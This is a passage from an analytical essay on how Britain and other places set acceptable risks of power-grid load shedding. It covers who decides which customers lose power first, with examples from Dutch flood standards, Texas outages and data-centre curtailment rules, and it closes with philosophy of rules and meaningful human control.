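Some of these frequencies are partly choices. In the 2024 edition, NESO expected a fall to 49.2 hertz once in 27 years, before counting any extra reserve. A year later, it expected one every 7 years. The estimate changed because NESO had re-examined the failures of recent years, not because the grid had become less secure. It concluded that large combined failures happen about once in 1.3 years, rather than once in 20 years as it had expected.

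Based on NESO's records, the largest combined failures would be expected once in 272 years. NESO assumed once in 30 years instead, to be cautious about events too rare to measure. With the extra 200 megawatts in place, its estimate for load shedding is also once in 30 years, so the estimate seems to come almost entirely from that assumption. Had NESO used once in 272 years, it would have estimated that disconnections were several times rarer. Yet the relays have operated twice since 1990, or about once in 18 years, although NESO had much less fast reserve on both occasions. There is no obvious way to decide between these figures.

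NESO also cautiously assumed that the frequency would already be slightly low when a failure happened and that batteries would respond as slowly as their contracts allow. These assumptions probably make the policy safer than estimated, but they also make it hard to tell how much risk Britain has actually accepted.

#### Consultation, review and refusal

NESO's consultation in spring 2025 drew seven responses, six from companies and technical bodies and one from an individual. Two respondents supported the lower minimum but wanted a slower reduction, one strongly opposed the lower minimum, and two worried about regional differences. Another found the subject too complex to judge, and the last thought NESO and Ofgem should determine the risk. The industry panel that oversees the grid's security standard then voted four to none in favour, with three abstentions.

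Ofgem thought this was too little engagement, so it held its own consultation and received fifteen responses. Bell counted six in favour and nine against. He was unimpressed by the panel and wrote that it would be disappointing if members who understood the engineering and had concerns had abstained rather than voting against. He also saw little value in a check by the consultancy Accenture, because it tested only whether NESO had followed its own process.

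Bell agreed with NESO's general approach and thought lower inertia need not add undue risk. His criticisms were mostly about evidence. He found it impossible to say whether the estimate of once in 23 years for a fall below 49.2 hertz was right, because of how NESO had presented its probabilities. NESO's model also assumes one frequency for the whole country, but after a real fault the frequency differs from place to place, so relays may operate in one region and not in another. In NESO's simulation of the August 2019 event, the frequency fell much further than it really had, and NESO's report did not make clear why.

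Bell also found that NESO's method shows what each policy costs and how often the frequency would fall, but has no rule for deciding what probability is acceptable. He suggested giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, or setting an acceptable probability of triggering load shedding. He wanted NESO to lead a discussion across the sector about which combinations of probability and impact are acceptable.

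In December 2025 Ofgem refused the proposal, mainly because NESO had not shown with numbers why it appropriately balanced cost and remaining risk. Ofgem was also unclear about the current risk of grid frequency falling below 49.2 hertz, which it put at once in 23 years in December and once in 7.3 years in May 2026. NESO's tables give the first figure for the new policy and the second for a grid without extra reserve. Britain already had 100 megawatts of extra reserve at the time, which suggests the true figure was about once in 13 years.

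#### The 2026 follow-up

NESO responded in March 2026 with a fuller account of its methods. A consultancy had rebuilt the frequency simulation in different software and obtained the same results. This is good evidence against programming errors, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are right. NESO again argued that lowering the minimum inertia barely changes the risk but sharply cuts the cost, and it did not propose an acceptable probability.

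Ofgem approved the policy in May, satisfied that NESO had now explained its assumptions. It thereby accepted that grid frequency would fall below 49.2 hertz about once in 23 years and that a round of load shedding would occur about once in 30 years. Ofgem did not state in either of its decisions what rate it would have considered too high. It did secure a more cautious introduction, with ten weeks between the two reductions instead of the five NESO first planned.

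NESO will check the results before each stage becomes permanent and can reverse a change if something goes wrong. It aims to collect data from at least 20 half-hour periods in the new range of inertia at each stage, and to observe at least one major disturbance. Ten hours of operation can reveal problems that appear often, such as unexpected oscillations, but can't show whether an event expected once in 30 years will be that rare.

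Because of the long review, NESO could not finish a new report by April 2026. Each report takes it about six months to prepare, according to Ofgem's *SQSS FRCR 2026 Authority Decision* (2026). Ofgem waived the requirement for that year, so the next report will be the 2027 edition.

### Should wealth decide who is protected from floods?

The Dutch government has set numerical limits on flood risk for decades. After a storm surge killed 1,836 people in 1953, it appointed the Delta Committee, which recommended that dikes in Central Holland withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. Regions of lower economic value received a standard of once in 4,000 years, including most of Zeeland, where more people had died in 1953 than in any other province.

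The mathematician David van Dantzig supplied the committee's economic reasoning. Raising a dike costs money but makes a flood less likely, and the best height is the one at which the last centimetre costs as much as the damage it prevents. In a simplified version:

best yearly chance of flooding = (cost per metre × interest rate) / (effect per metre × damage)

The interest rate turns the one-off cost of building into a yearly cost. The effect per metre measures how quickly extra height reduces the chance of a flood. Suppose, using invented figures, that an extra metre costs €100 million, the interest rate is 4 per cent and the effect per metre is 2.5, so ten more centimetres cut the chance of a flood by about 22 per cent. If a flood would do €16 billion of damage, the optimal chance of a flood is €4 million / (2.5 × €16 billion), or 1 in 10,000. If it would do €6.4 billion of damage, the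 optimal chance is 1 in 4,000. Two regions with identical dikes and seas can therefore end up with different standards purely because a flood would do more damage in one of them.

Van Dantzig's calculation for Central Holland gave a chance of about 1 in 125,000, but the committee chose 1 in 10,000 for the water level, partly because a sound dike should not fail as soon as the water reaches its design level.

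Someone who lives for 80 years behind a dike built to the stricter standard has about a 0.8 per cent chance of seeing the water exceed the design level at least once, compared with about 2 per cent behind a dike built to the other standard.

There is a reasonable argument for the difference. A country has limited money for dikes, and spending it where it prevents the most damage leaves the country as a whole better off. Rich regions also tend to be densely populated, so protecting property often protects more lives. And giving Zeeland the stricter standard might take money from roads or hospitals that would save more people.

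However, drowning is just as bad for a person whose neighbours own less property. The formula can also reinforce existing differences in protection, because companies prefer to build where protection is good, and their buildings then justify even better protection. Van Dantzig's reasoning works well for warehouses, which an owner can insure and rebuild, but less well for deaths, unless the calculation gives every life the same value and that value is large enough to affect the result.

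The Dutch have since changed the system in a way that answers much of this objection. Under rules that took effect in 2017, everyone living behind the main dikes should have a yearly chance of dying in a flood no higher than 1 in 100,000. The government sets stricter standards where a flood could kill many people at once or cause very large economic damage. Wealthier areas can still get extra protection, but poorer areas no longer fall below the minimum because they have less to lose financially. Treating people in thinly populated areas as equals sometimes means spending more on their protection than cost-benefit analysis alone would justify.

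Britain's frequency policy has no equivalent minimum. Ofgem approved an expected number of disconnections for the whole country but did not limit how often any one district, or any one person on a ventilator, may lose power.

### Who should have the authority?

Experts have the strongest claim to make the estimates. Few people outside the industry could judge how quickly a battery responds or how often two power stations fail together, and it took a specialist like Bell to identify what was missing from NESO's evidence. But knowing that load shedding will happen once in 30 years is not enough to decide whether that is acceptable. Experts can also share their industry's assumptions, and the abstentions on the industry panel suggest that some members preferred not to challenge a colleague's proposal openly.

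A regulator can at least refuse, as Ofgem did in December 2025. The delay may have cost consumers about £8 million a month, if NESO's estimate of the savings is right, but Ofgem obtained better evidence and a slower introduction. Ofgem has a legal duty to protect consumers, but it isn't elected, and it relied on a model that NESO built and ran. It is also unclear what standard Ofgem could hold NESO to after a blackout. Bell found the rules too ambiguous for an investigation to reach firm conclusions about what the operator was supposed to do.

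An elected parliament has a better claim to decide what risk people must bear. Dutch law has set flood standards since 1996, so citizens can look up the figure for their area and vote for a candidate who promises to change it. However, legislators are slow to revise standards and may overreact to the last disaster.

The people who would lose power have had very little part in the British decision. Anyone could answer Ofgem's consultation, but most respondents to such consultations have a professional or commercial interest. NESO's three webinars attracted between 26 and 34 people each. Regen, which represents electricity storage companies, urged Ofgem to approve both the lower inertia and the extra fast reserve. Batteries currently supply all of that reserve. Regen's advice may well be right, but it does not represent the views of patients or train passengers.

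Poor attendance doesn't prove that ordinary people are unable to decide such questions. In 2017 the South Korean government stopped building two nuclear reactors and asked a representative group of 471 citizens whether to continue. The citizens studied the arguments for about a month and then met for three days. Support for finishing the reactors rose from 37 to 60 per cent, largely because undecided members made up their minds, and the government resumed construction. A small majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future, which shows that the group could separate the two decisions.

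That is encouraging evidence, but it concerns a yes-or-no choice about a visible project. It is less certain that a citizens' group could choose between one disconnection in 23 years and one in 30, and asking it to would serve little purpose. The group could more usefully consider how much worse a national blackout is than a local one, whether people on medical equipment deserve a guaranteed minimum, and how much extra everyone should pay for that minimum. Experts could turn the answers into settings, and a regulator could check that they did so faithfully. The discussion Bell recommends would be a good place to start, provided it includes people from outside the electricity sector.

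## Choosing who loses service first

A country can decide how often its grid may disconnect customers without deciding which ones. Engineers at local network companies mostly make that second decision when they choose where to install load-shedding relays and the grid frequency that triggers each one. Their choices may not take effect until an emergency years later.

### How load shedding reaches a particular street

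Electricity reaches most customers through a substation, which lowers the voltage, and then a feeder, a line or cable serving a district. A load-shedding relay in the substation measures the voltage, which in Britain rises and falls about 50 times a second, and calculates the frequency from it. If the frequency drops to the relay's setting and stays there for a fraction of a second, the relay opens a breaker, cutting power to everyone beyond it without any information about who they are.

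Cutting too much demand at once would push the frequency too high, so engineers divide the cut into stages. If the first stage stops the frequency from falling, the later stages do not operate. The table uses figures from the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020) to show the share of demand that each British stage should remove. The committee brings together government, Ofgem and the industry.

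| Stage | Frequency | England and Wales | Southern Scotland | Northern Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.80 Hz | 5% | – | – |
| 2 | 48.75 Hz | 5% | – | – |
| 3 | 48.70 Hz | 10% | – | – |
| 4 | 48.60 Hz | 7.5% | – | 10% |
| 5 | 48.50 Hz | 7.5% | 10% | – |
| 6 | 48.40 Hz | 7.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 48.20 Hz | 7.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 48.00 Hz | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 47.80 Hz | 5% | – | – |
| Total | | 60% | 40% | 40% |

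The settings already favour some regions over others. If the frequency fell to 48.6 hertz, England and Wales would lose 27.5 per cent of their demand, northern Scotland 10 per cent and southern Scotland nothing. Each network company must spread every stage of disconnection as evenly as it reasonably can across its area, but it chooses which substations to disconnect.

A hospital usually shares its supply with nearby homes because network builders run cables along streets and connect whoever is there. A separate line for every essential site would be expensive. British relays also tend to act at 33 kilovolts, well above the level of the individual feeder. According to *System HILP Event Demand Disconnection (SHEDD)* (Scott and Cunningham, 2021), a review for the grid operator and one of the network companies, one relay at that voltage trips a whole substation. An engineer who wants to keep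 the hospital connected therefore has to keep its neighbours connected too, and disconnect another district instead.

### What the relays cut on 9 August 2019

When the frequency reached 48.8 hertz on 9 August 2019, stage one should have removed 5 per cent of demand. It removed about 4 per cent, or 892 megawatts, according to Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020). The cut affected 1.15 million customers. Ofgem attributes the shortfall mainly to some relays never operating, because the frequency only just crossed the threshold and the rules allow relays a small measuring error.

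The cut also relieved the grid less than its size suggests. Demand on the national transmission grid fell by only about 350 megawatts because about 550 megawatts of local generation went offline at the same moment. The relays had probably disconnected most of those generators along with their districts, though nobody recorded the generators closely enough to be sure. Ofgem found that some network companies had cut off generators that were helping to hold up the frequency. The companies disconnected about 3,300 customers for each megawatt of relief the grid received, compared with about 1,300 for each megawatt of demand they removed.

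The two hospitals on the disconnected circuits switched to their own generators. A commuter railway on Merseyside lost power to its trains. Backup power failed to start automatically at some water pumping stations, and pressure dropped for about 3,000 customers. In Scotland, where nobody should have lost power at 48.8 hertz, a relay with the wrong setting cut off another 22 megawatts.

Disconnecting a hospital broke no rule, because the Grid Code, which sets the technical requirements for the British grid, did not oblige network companies to protect essential services. The industry had not agreed what an essential service was. In its report, Ofgem partly defends this on the grounds that relays generally can't isolate a single site, that load shedding is rare and brief, and that hospitals and airports should have working backup power. That argument is fairly convincing for a hospital with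 a tested generator, since all customers had their supply back within 45 minutes, but it is much weaker for someone at home on a ventilator.

Ofgem was less comfortable with how the companies chose areas for stage one. Some gave considerably more thought than others to what was in each area, so a hospital's chance of disconnection depended partly on which company served it. Ofgem now expects companies to consider how to avoid critical sites in the early stages. This expectation does not extend to the later stages, which together cover over half of demand in England and Wales.

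### Texas in 2021: too few circuits left to rotate

In a long shortage, operators can switch off circuits by hand and rotate the cuts, restoring one district after a few hours and disconnecting the next. Texas operators tried this in February 2021, when extreme cold froze power stations and gas equipment and sharply raised demand for heating. They had to cut 20,000 megawatts and keep cuts in place for nearly three days. The state's health department later attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from the cold.

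Rotation broke down because so many circuits were off limits, as NERC's *Managing Underfrequency Load Shed Obligations and Service to Critical Loads* describes. NERC is the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Operators had to avoid circuits serving hospitals, public safety, military sites and gas facilities. They also had to leave alone, as far as possible, the circuits with automatic relays, in case the frequency suddenly fell and the grid needed them. What remained had to carry the whole cut:

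share of time without power = power to cut / load available for rotation

Suppose a utility has 1,000 megawatts of demand, of which 350 is critical and 250 is on circuits reserved for automatic shedding. The remaining 400 megawatts are on circuits that can take turns losing power. If the utility must cut 100 megawatts, each of these circuits is off a quarter of the time, or six hours a day. If it must cut 400 megawatts, they are all off all the time, while everyone else keeps their power. Some Texans lost power for days in this way.

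The reserve for automatic shedding was larger than the grid needed. Texas utilities had to keep 25 per cent of their load on automatic relays. As they switched off other circuits, the reserved share of the remaining load grew, reaching as much as 60 per cent at several utilities. In the invented case, 600 megawatts remain after the cut, so a 25 per cent reserve would be 150 megawatts. The utility could release 100 of its 250 reserved megawatts and rotate the cut over 500, which would give each circuit nearly five hours of power a day. Releasing some reserved circuits would also be safer, because relays that removed 60 per cent of the remaining load could send the frequency too high. Some Texas operators got permission to use reserved circuits during the storm, and the state has since written this into its rules. This works only where a utility can measure the load on those circuits during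 the emergency.

Many gas wells and compressors run on electricity, but their owners often hadn't registered them as critical, so utilities cut some of them off. This reduced the fuel reaching power stations and made the shortage worse, although frozen equipment was a bigger cause. Registering more gas sites helps to prevent this, but every new critical site removes another circuit from the rotating outages. NERC recommends ranking critical customers, since some can manage for several hours without power. It also accepts that operators may have to disconnect some critical sites in severe conditions.

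### Five rules applied to three feeders

Suppose a grid must cut demand by 5 megawatts on a cold, bright afternoon, and an engineer can choose among three feeders to disconnect. The figures are invented.

| Feeder | Customers | Demand | Solar output | Relief if cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 homes | 5 MW | None | 5 MW |
| B | 1,000 electrically heated homes and a clinic | 5 MW (4 MW homes, 1 MW clinic) | None | 5 MW |
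| C | One factory | 5 MW | 3 MW | 2 MW |

Disconnecting the **fewest customers** would mean choosing C, which serves only the factory. But this also disconnects the factory's solar panels, so demand on the grid falls by only 2 megawatts, 3 short of what is needed, and the frequency keeps falling until another stage operates. At night C would have worked well, because opening the same breaker would have cut demand by the full 5 megawatts. Among the feeders that do provide 5 megawatts, B has the fewest customers, and one of them is the clinic.

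**Protecting essential services** means keeping B on because it supplies the clinic. Cutting C would not be enough, so the engineer has to cut A, and four thousand households lose power instead of one thousand. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the clinic does and whether it has a generator.

To find the **least economic loss**, the engineer needs a value of lost load for each kind of customer. Suppose it is £10,000 per megawatt-hour for homes and £50,000 for the clinic. An hour's cut then costs £50,000 on A and £90,000 on B, so the engineer cuts A. If the clinic has a generator that always works, cutting B affects only the homes and costs £40,000, so the engineer cuts B instead. B remains the cheaper choice as long as the generator starts more than four times in five. Few people would accept a one-in-five chance of a clinic losing power to save £10,000, which suggests that the £50,000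 figure omits most of what matters.

**Equal shares by rotation** would have A and B take turns. An automatic cut happens within a few seconds, too fast for taking turns, but a network company could change the stage-one feeders every year. Load shedding in Britain is rare, with eleven years between the last two cases, so this would equalise people's chances of being cut, but one district would still take the whole of the next cut. Rotation would work more like a lottery, though it would at least stop the same district from always being first.

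**Priority to the vulnerable** may conflict with protecting the clinic. If twelve people on A depend on medical equipment at home and only two on B do, sparing the larger group means cutting B. An engineer can find a clinic on a map, but patients at home are harder to track because people move, fall ill and recover, and many never tell the network company. A rule that protects buildings is therefore easier to apply, and it may be adopted at the expense of patients who live in ordinary houses.

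Scott and Cunningham considered several of these ideas for Britain. They advised against using the value of lost load as the main basis for placing relays, though it could break ties between otherwise equally suitable substations. They also noted that network companies already consider customers when placing relays.

The shortlisted changes are mostly technical. Companies could recalculate the relay settings within about two years and at little cost. They could also have relays switch themselves off whenever a district exports power, which would take two to four years and need a change to the Grid Code. The second change would stop the worst mistakes, but it wouldn't help with feeder C, which is still importing 2 megawatts. It could also shift cuts on sunny afternoons towards districts with few solar panels, which may well be poorer.

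The third change would move the relays down to 11 kilovolts, so that companies could trip single feeders instead of whole substations. It would take five to seven years and cost considerably more. If the clinic had its own 11-kilovolt feeder, an engineer could cut power to B's homes without cutting off the clinic. Finer control would allow fairer choices, but companies would have more choices to justify. As long as one relay covers a whole substation, a company can say with some truth that it could not spare the hospital.

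Backup power avoids part of the problem by protecting the site instead of the whole circuit. In May 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted a programme to help pay for emergency power supplies at hospitals, nursing homes and water utilities (*PUC of Texas Adopts Rule for Texas Backup Power Package Program*, 2026). Each site that can power itself for a few hours could, in principle, free a circuit for rotating outages.

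### Measuring unfairness, and what it costs to reduce it

Researchers comparing night-time satellite images of Texas found that areas with a high share of minority residents were about four times as likely to go dark in February 2021 as mostly white areas. The images don't distinguish deliberate cuts from storm damage, and the difference could have arisen without any utility intending it. For example, if hospitals and government buildings cluster in certain districts, keeping their circuits on also keeps the power on for their neighbours.

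A planner who wants to avoid lopsided cuts needs a way to measure them. Fang, Wang and Ding (2024), in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*, adapt the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. They first divide the power cut in each district by that district's demand, giving a share r between 0 and 1. They then compare every district with every other:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2n(n − 1) × average r)

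Here n is the number of districts. G is 0 if they all lose the same share of their supply, and 1 if one district bears the entire cut.

Fang and colleagues tested this on a standard model network with 14 connection points. They doubled its demand to 518 megawatts and removed the largest generator, which left 440 megawatts of capacity, so the network had to shed at least 78 megawatts. An optimiser that only minimised cost placed the whole cut at three points and left one of them with almost no power, because of limits and losses on the lines leading there. When the researchers capped G at 0.05, the cut spread across most of the network. The total cost rose by 1.27 per cent, nearly all of it from cutting about 1 megawatt more.

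That is a small sacrifice for near-equality, at least in one small network after one failure. But the optimiser could reduce supply slightly at each point, whereas a relay on a feeder disconnects everyone or no one. The measure also does not account for need. In the three-feeder example, cutting A alone and cutting B alone both give G = 1, so the measure cannot help in choosing between the homes and the clinic.

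*Adaptive Under-Frequency Load Shedding in Power Systems with Socio-Technical Criticality Functions*, by Aghajan, Jimenez Aparicio and colleagues, bases the order of disconnection on need. Each block of load gets a criticality score, which could reflect residents' age or income as well as the presence of essential services. When a generator fails, the program estimates the shortage from how fast the frequency is falling. It then disconnects blocks, starting with the lowest score, until it has removed enough load to cover the shortage.

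They simulated the loss of six different generators on a simplified model of Quebec's grid, with 20 blocks in Montreal and 20 around Quebec City. They compared the scored method with two others, one dividing the cuts between the two cities in proportion to demand and the other dividing them equally. The frequency behaved much the same under all three, though often slightly worse under the scored method.

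Aghajan and colleagues measured harm by multiplying each disconnected block by its score and adding up the results. By this measure, the scored method did less harm than proportional cuts in two of the six cases and more in one. In two others, both methods disconnected everything available, and the sixth needed no cuts. In the best case, the harm fell from 1.18 to 0.94, partly because the program cut less power overall. The scores were examples, and the researchers say that setting real ones might need advice from local authorities and data on how outages affect different groups. So engineers can probably follow a social ranking without endangering the grid, but somebody would still need to supply it, and the ranking matters least in the worst emergencies, when nearly everyone loses power.

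### Putting data centres first

A data centre can draw as much power as a city, and disconnecting it doesn't leave any homes without heating. In June 2025 Texas passed a law that moves new data centres towards the front of the queue for disconnection. Travis Kavulla, an executive at the power company NRG, told Utility Dive that the law could prevent a repeat of 2021, when millions of homes lost power while nearby industrial plants kept running.

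The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), usually called Senate Bill 6, doesn't literally rank data centres first. It works through several separate powers:

- Customers that connect directly to the high-voltage grid after 31 December 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility curtail them when it is disconnecting ordinary customers. Critical industrial sites and critical gas facilities are exempt.
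- ERCOT, the grid operator, can order new sites of 75 megawatts or more that have substantial backup generation to use it or reduce their demand. It must first call on the reserves it buys in the market, apart from those that respond to frequency.
- ERCOT must also create a voluntary scheme that pays large customers to cut back, with at least 24 hours' notice.
- For new large customers that share a connection with an existing power station, the regulator can impose extra conditions.

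The Public Utility Commission of Texas set out the extra conditions in *16 TAC §25.205* (2026) and first applied the law to a shared site that year. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), a law firm's account, describes an order of 24 July on a planned 260-megawatt AI data centre beside a wind farm. The data centre must be able to shut down completely within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, and it is not paid for doing so. ERCOT should give an hour's warning when practicable.

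The developers objected that another data centre at the same wind farm was already required to shut down in an emergency. Together the two would have to give up 525.5 megawatts, though the wind farm could produce only 265.5. The commission replied that if only one shut down, the other would use the wind power before it reached the grid. The developers also warned that sudden shutdowns could damage servers and destroy data. The commission treated that as a commercial risk the developers had accepted in return for a faster connection.

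This appeal to consent is the best argument for cutting power to data centres first. A company can read the conditions and build elsewhere, while a family on feeder A never agreed to any. But the company's customers may not have agreed either, and they could include a hospital or an ambulance service whose records are on those servers. A grid operator generally doesn't know what a data centre is running. The cut-off date is also hard to defend as fair, since an identical data centre that connected in 2025 is exempt from the requirement. Utility Dive reported that power companies and a gas producer raised a more practical objection, that strict conditions could discourage developers from building beside power stations.

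The 30-minute requirement suits shortages like the one in February 2021, which operators could see developing. It would have been too slow in August 2019, when Britain needed to cut demand within seconds. Relays could disconnect data centres that quickly, but removing several hundred megawatts in one block would cut more demand than a small shortage requires.

Texas has continued to adjust its terms. In June 2026 ERCOT opened a route for large customers who agree to curtailment when local lines are full, according to Utility Dive. In August the governor paused new data centre connections for an audit of the queue, which had reached 474 gigawatts. In September the commission adopted connection standards that dropped a non-refundable fee and extended deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Those concessions left the curtailment powers in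 the statute.

How much these measures protect households depends on how much demand the new data centres add. Utility Dive reported in 2025 that the consultancy Aurora expected 35 gigawatts of data centres in ERCOT's area by 2030 and thought up to half of that could help in an emergency. That would be up to 17.5 gigawatts, nearly as much as operators cut in 2021. But a data centre that adds 200 megawatts to a grid already short of power has to give up all 200 to leave other customers no worse off than they would have been without it. If it gives up only 100, some of them have to lose power to cover the rest.

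## Whether moral limits can be written in advance

Texas let utilities curtail new data centres in a shortage, and British engineers chose which substations to disconnect first. Both decided whose interests would give way before anyone knew what the emergency would be like. A critic might object to the order they chose, but a deeper objection is that nobody should decide such things in advance, because a moral decision needs somebody who can see the case. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this for decades, using examples such as parks, promises and runaway trolleys, and more recently self-driving cars and weapons.

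### The case for deciding early

Suppose a self-driving car is carrying five passengers when a heavy truck swerves into its lane. A head-on crash would kill all five, but turning onto the pavement would probably kill an elderly pedestrian. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, use this case to ask how people should program such cars. The case resembles the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in which a bystander can save five people on a railway track only by causing the death of one. Several writers had treated the two problems as nearly the same.

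Nyholm and Smids disagree, largely because of who decides and when. The bystander decides alone, within seconds, and may consider only the number of lives at stake. The people who program a car have months to consult engineers, lawyers, ethicists and ordinary citizens, and can take account of anything they think relevant. When the car swerves or brakes, it carries out a decision they have already made.

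Planners can also consider probabilities, which the trolley problem leaves out. The car's software can only estimate the truck's weight, the road's grip and the pedestrian's chance of jumping clear. Many people who would refuse to take an action certain to kill the pedestrian might accept a 1 per cent chance of killing him to save five others. Unlike a driver in the last half-second before a crash, a planner can work out how much risk to accept.

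All of this applies to load shedding. An engineer with a year to plan can find out which substations supply hospitals and simulate the loss of each one, while an operator with three seconds could do little more than react. Decisions made in advance are also easier to coordinate. Nyholm and Smids think letting each owner choose how a car behaves in a crash would make coordination harder and reduce safety. Similarly, if every British network company picked its own trigger frequency, the stages of load shedding would no longer add up to a planned total.

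Refusing to decide early leaves the outcome to whatever the system does by default. Nyholm and Smids argue that leaving a car unprogrammed for unavoidable crashes means knowingly giving up a responsibility to control what happens in traffic. If nobody chose the order in which to disconnect customers, they would still lose power in some order, and that order would depend on where the relays happened to be installed.

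One weakness in this case is that planners may do less than they could. British network companies had years to consider what was in each area, but Ofgem found that some had given it much less thought than others. More time also doesn't remove the moral question. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments for setting trolley cases aside and maintains that they can inform the programming of vehicles. Somebody still has to decide how much risk to one pedestrian is acceptable for the sake of five passengers, and the planner, unlike the driver, can't see the actual road.

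### Why a rule may miss the case

H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, made the classic argument about the limits of rules using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes a child's electric toy car. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart says every general rule has an "open texture", meaning that at some point its application becomes uncertain and somebody has to choose.

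Hart thought better drafting would not fix this, because the wording is only part of the problem. People who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are incomplete too. The people who banned vehicles from the park wanted quiet, but they never decided how much of it to give up for children with toy cars, because they hadn't thought of toy cars.

A threshold of 48.8 hertz is not vague, but Hart also considered rules of this kind. Rule-makers can pick a few features and apply the rule whenever those are present, whatever else is true. They gain certainty, though they must settle future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". A relay is an almost pure example, because its designers excluded every consideration that could have made a case doubtful.

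Hart pictured a rule as having a core of clear cases surrounded by a margin of uncertain ones. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller thought this conceded too little. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller answered with a counterexample meant to show that a rule's wording alone never determines the result. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958), local people want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet few would think the rule against vehicles in the park was meant to keep it out. So a rule can give the wrong result in clear cases as well as uncertain ones. For automation, errors in clear cases are more worrying because engineers look for trouble in uncertain cases and tend to trust the rule in clear ones.

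Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, doubts that moral thinking needs principles at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he argues that a fact that favours an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. He calls this the holism of reasons. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Likewise, a hospital's backup generator is normally a reason to disconnect its circuit before others, but it may be no reason at all after two days without fuel deliveries.

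Dancy distinguishes two kinds of principle, both with close counterparts in a control room. An absolute principle condemns or requires every action of a certain type, as a relay opens whenever the frequency reaches its setting. Under a contributory principle, some feature always counts for or against an action, but it must still be weighed with the other features. An optimiser that adds a fixed penalty for each disconnected home works roughly this way. Dancy thinks neither kind describes reasons correctly, because a feature's weight ought to change with the circumstances. He says principles are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need.

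Emergencies make it even harder to write moral limits in advance. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that crises will continue to bring surprises however advanced technology becomes. Some risks can't be imagined beforehand, and others are known to somebody who doesn't recognise them as risks.

#### What defenders of principles reply

Defenders of principles can accept much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) sets out several of their replies. One is that reasons may vary with context in a regular way, so people can write down the conditions that cancel or reverse them. The philosopher Richard Holton suggests reading a principle as ending with an unstated "that's it." On this reading, a lie is wrong if no other principle overrides this given the facts. People can use such a principle because they notice when something else matters,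 but a relay can use it only if an engineer has specified what else matters and connected a sensor to detect it.

A more useful reply for infrastructure is that the principles that explain why an action is right can differ from those that help people act well. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success in the stock market is, but "have a diversified portfolio" is better advice. A relay's setting is like the advice. People can use 48.8 hertz because they believe it leads to better results than the available alternatives, without believing that the number is morally special.

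The reviewer of Jonathan Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* remarked that Dancy's definition of particularism, read literally, is obviously true, since people can think morally without a stock of principles. Whether such thinking is more reliable than a rule at four in the morning, with only seconds to decide, is a question about performance, and Dancy's examples don't bear on it.

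### Control as a property of the whole arrangement

Both sides so far compare a rule with a person. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven instead ask whether the people, machines and institutions together are under human control. They began with autonomous weapons, where campaigners had demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that a person's presence is not enough. Somebody who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. But a person can control an outcome from far away and long before it happens, if the arrangement meets two conditions.

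**Tracking** requires that the system respond, in a way people can demonstrate and verify, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. It doesn't matter how many layers of software lie between the person and the effect. The test is about what would happen if things were different:

- If the reason for acting were present, the system would act.
- If the reason were absent, the system would not act.

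Both must hold across a wide variety of conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves and huskies. It gave good results, but it was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

**Tracing** requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who can't control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because they chose to drink. Because the same person has to meet both parts, the condition fails if programmers know a machine's weaknesses but think its use is somebody else's business, while the commanders who accept responsibility overestimate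 the machine, leaving a responsibility gap.

#### A load-shedding relay

Load shedding disconnects some customers to keep the power on for the rest. A relay measures only frequency, which normally falls low enough to trigger it only when disconnection is needed for that purpose. In August 2019, frequency fell that far, disconnection was needed, and British relays acted. On ordinary days neither condition holds, and the relays leave customers connected. But frequency is an imperfect guide. The British relays also cut off districts whose small generators were supporting the grid.

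A relay doesn't respond to the presence of a hospital, but the whole arrangement around it can. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers as well as those of an operator. If an engineer keeps hospital substations out of the early stages of load shedding and updates the list when a hospital moves, the arrangement responds to hospitals. If the list is twenty years old, the arrangement protects the substations that served hospitals then, whether or not they still do.

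Tracing looks easy for a device this simple, because any protection engineer can understand what it does. It is less certain that the engineer expects to be held responsible for a patient on the circuit. The Grid Code sets the percentages, a network company picks the substations and a hospital manager looks after the generator, so everyone involved could reasonably suppose that someone else had thought about the patient. Understanding can also be lost over time. Some of the people who knew the reasons for the British settings have presumably retired since the last full review in 2001.

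#### A learned controller

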